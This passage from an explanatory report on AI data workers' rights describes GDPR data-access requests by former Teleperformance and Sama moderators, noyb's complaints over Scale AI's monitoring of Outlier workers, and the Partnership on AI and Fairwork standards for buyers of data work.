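| Outsourcing firm's employee in Nairobi | If Kenya ratifies and a platform is involved | No |

### Requesting the records

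The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can sometimes help workers the directive doesn't cover. It lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which can include their contracts, payslips and performance ratings. The organisation has one month to reply, or three in complex cases.

Tighanimine and colleagues helped five former workers, three from Teleperformance and two from Sama, use this right to request their files. Each worker first listed the data they knew their employer had collected. With help from a data-protection specialist, they then asked the company whether it held data about them and, once it confirmed that it did, requested particular kinds of record. If something was missing, they sent up to three further requests. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025.

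Both companies initially replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR, but they handed over at least some records after the workers pointed to the companies' European operations. No court or regulator ruled on whether the GDPR applied. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that it covers any organisation that moves personal data into or out of the EU. The text of the regulation is narrower. It applies to data handled in connection with an organisation's establishment in the EU, or to companies elsewhere that serve or monitor people there. It is therefore easier to argue that the GDPR covers Teleperformance, which has its headquarters in Paris, than Sama, which is based in San Francisco and has offices in the Netherlands.

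Teleperformance made the requests difficult. Its online form didn't let workers request access to their data and a portable copy of it at the same time. Its emails came from an address that didn't accept replies, and one included a broken link. The company offered payslips through a staff website, but two of the three workers had lost their login details and the third couldn't download the files. It told one of the three that it had deleted that worker's attendance records, appraisals and security-camera footage, which it keeps for only 12 or 20 months after someone leaves.

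Such deletion may be proper, since the GDPR also bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. But it means workers get the fullest record if they ask while still employed, when they have most to fear from annoying their employer.

Sama returned four folders of documents for each worker, but the gaps differed from worker to worker. One worker's files lacked payslips and a performance rating, and the first copy of the confidentiality agreement was missing a page with 8 of its 17 clauses. The worker got the full agreement only after asking again. Follow-up requests produced nothing more for the other four workers.

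The contracts left much for the employers to decide. Teleperformance could require extra hours beyond a 45- to 48-hour week and change a worker's duties at its discretion. One of its workers earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month. Teleperformance and Sama both offered bonuses of up to 20 per cent of monthly pay for meeting targets, but the contracts didn't specify the targets. Sama gave one worker a performance rating of zero along with a raise of 1,400 shillings.

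These five workers had already spoken publicly about their jobs, so they may not be typical. Workers can use such contracts as evidence in a labour dispute, but they may need to consult a lawyer first if they have signed a confidentiality agreement like Sama's.

The requests also show what the law requires of record-keeping. A company that can calculate a moderator's accuracy every day should be able to send her the results. Tighanimine and colleagues recommend that developers structure workers' data so that it is easy to retrieve, and build tools for answering requests.

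### The complaints about Outlier

The GDPR also limits what a platform may collect. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI, each on behalf of one worker. Scale AI runs Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelance workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Two complaints went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. A company with a main office in the EU would usually deal with a single lead regulator, but Scale AI has no main office there (Rijo, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026).

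The complaints allege that Outlier let outside companies track people while they worked. A May 2026 recording of one Dutch worker's network traffic showed the web page connecting to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The French complaint alleges that one of these firms, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing. noyb also objects to repeated face scans for identity checks, and says that Scale AI didn't answer workers' requests for their data.

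Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate", and said it discloses its practices and obtains workers' consent. It told Reuters it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

The company has a reasonable case for some checks, because clients pay for answers from qualified people, and contractors sometimes let a chatbot do the work or borrow someone else's identity. But these concerns justify a face scan much better than a LinkedIn tracker, so regulators will have to consider each kind of data collection separately.

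Consent is hard to rely on for monitoring at work, because under the GDPR people must be free to refuse. On some projects, Outlier uses a tool that takes an image of the worker's screen about once a minute. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Scale AI's notice bases this tool on "legitimate interests" rather than consent. The company has to weigh those interests against the worker's rights. Workers can refuse the tool, but then can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

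The notice says that the images can include other tabs, notifications and personal content, and that an automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases based on a single image. In the EU, this design could conflict with both the directive and the GDPR. A program that analyses a screenshot containing a message from a friend may be processing a private conversation, and a person has to decide on any suspension. Capturing only the task window would avoid much of the privacy problem.

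### Ratings and advice for buyers

Companies can also adopt voluntary standards. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups. In its guidelines for buyers of data work, it recommends paying at least a local living wage, testing a task on a small scale first, giving workers clear instructions and making it easy for them to ask questions. A trial can show that a task takes longer than the buyer assumed, before thousands of people are underpaid for it. But buyers can ignore the guidelines without penalty, and there is little evidence of their effect.

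Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, puts more pressure on companies by publishing scores out of ten, based on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Tighanimine and colleagues recount that Sama at first met none of the thresholds. Sama then supplied more evidence and made 24 policy changes. It scored 5 in 2023, but fell to 3 in the 2024/25 assessment.

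The 24 changes suggest that a rating can influence a company that cares about its reputation. The score's rise to 5 overstates that influence if better paperwork accounts for part of the rise, and the later fall shows that a good score may not last. Fairwork also depended on Sama's voluntary cooperation for its evidence. Sama had promised to make one-year contracts the default where possible, and otherwise to match contracts to the length of a project. Tighanimine and colleagues obtained records of a Sama worker whose contract was renewed for a single week, but the records don't give the date of the renewal, so it may have come before the promise.
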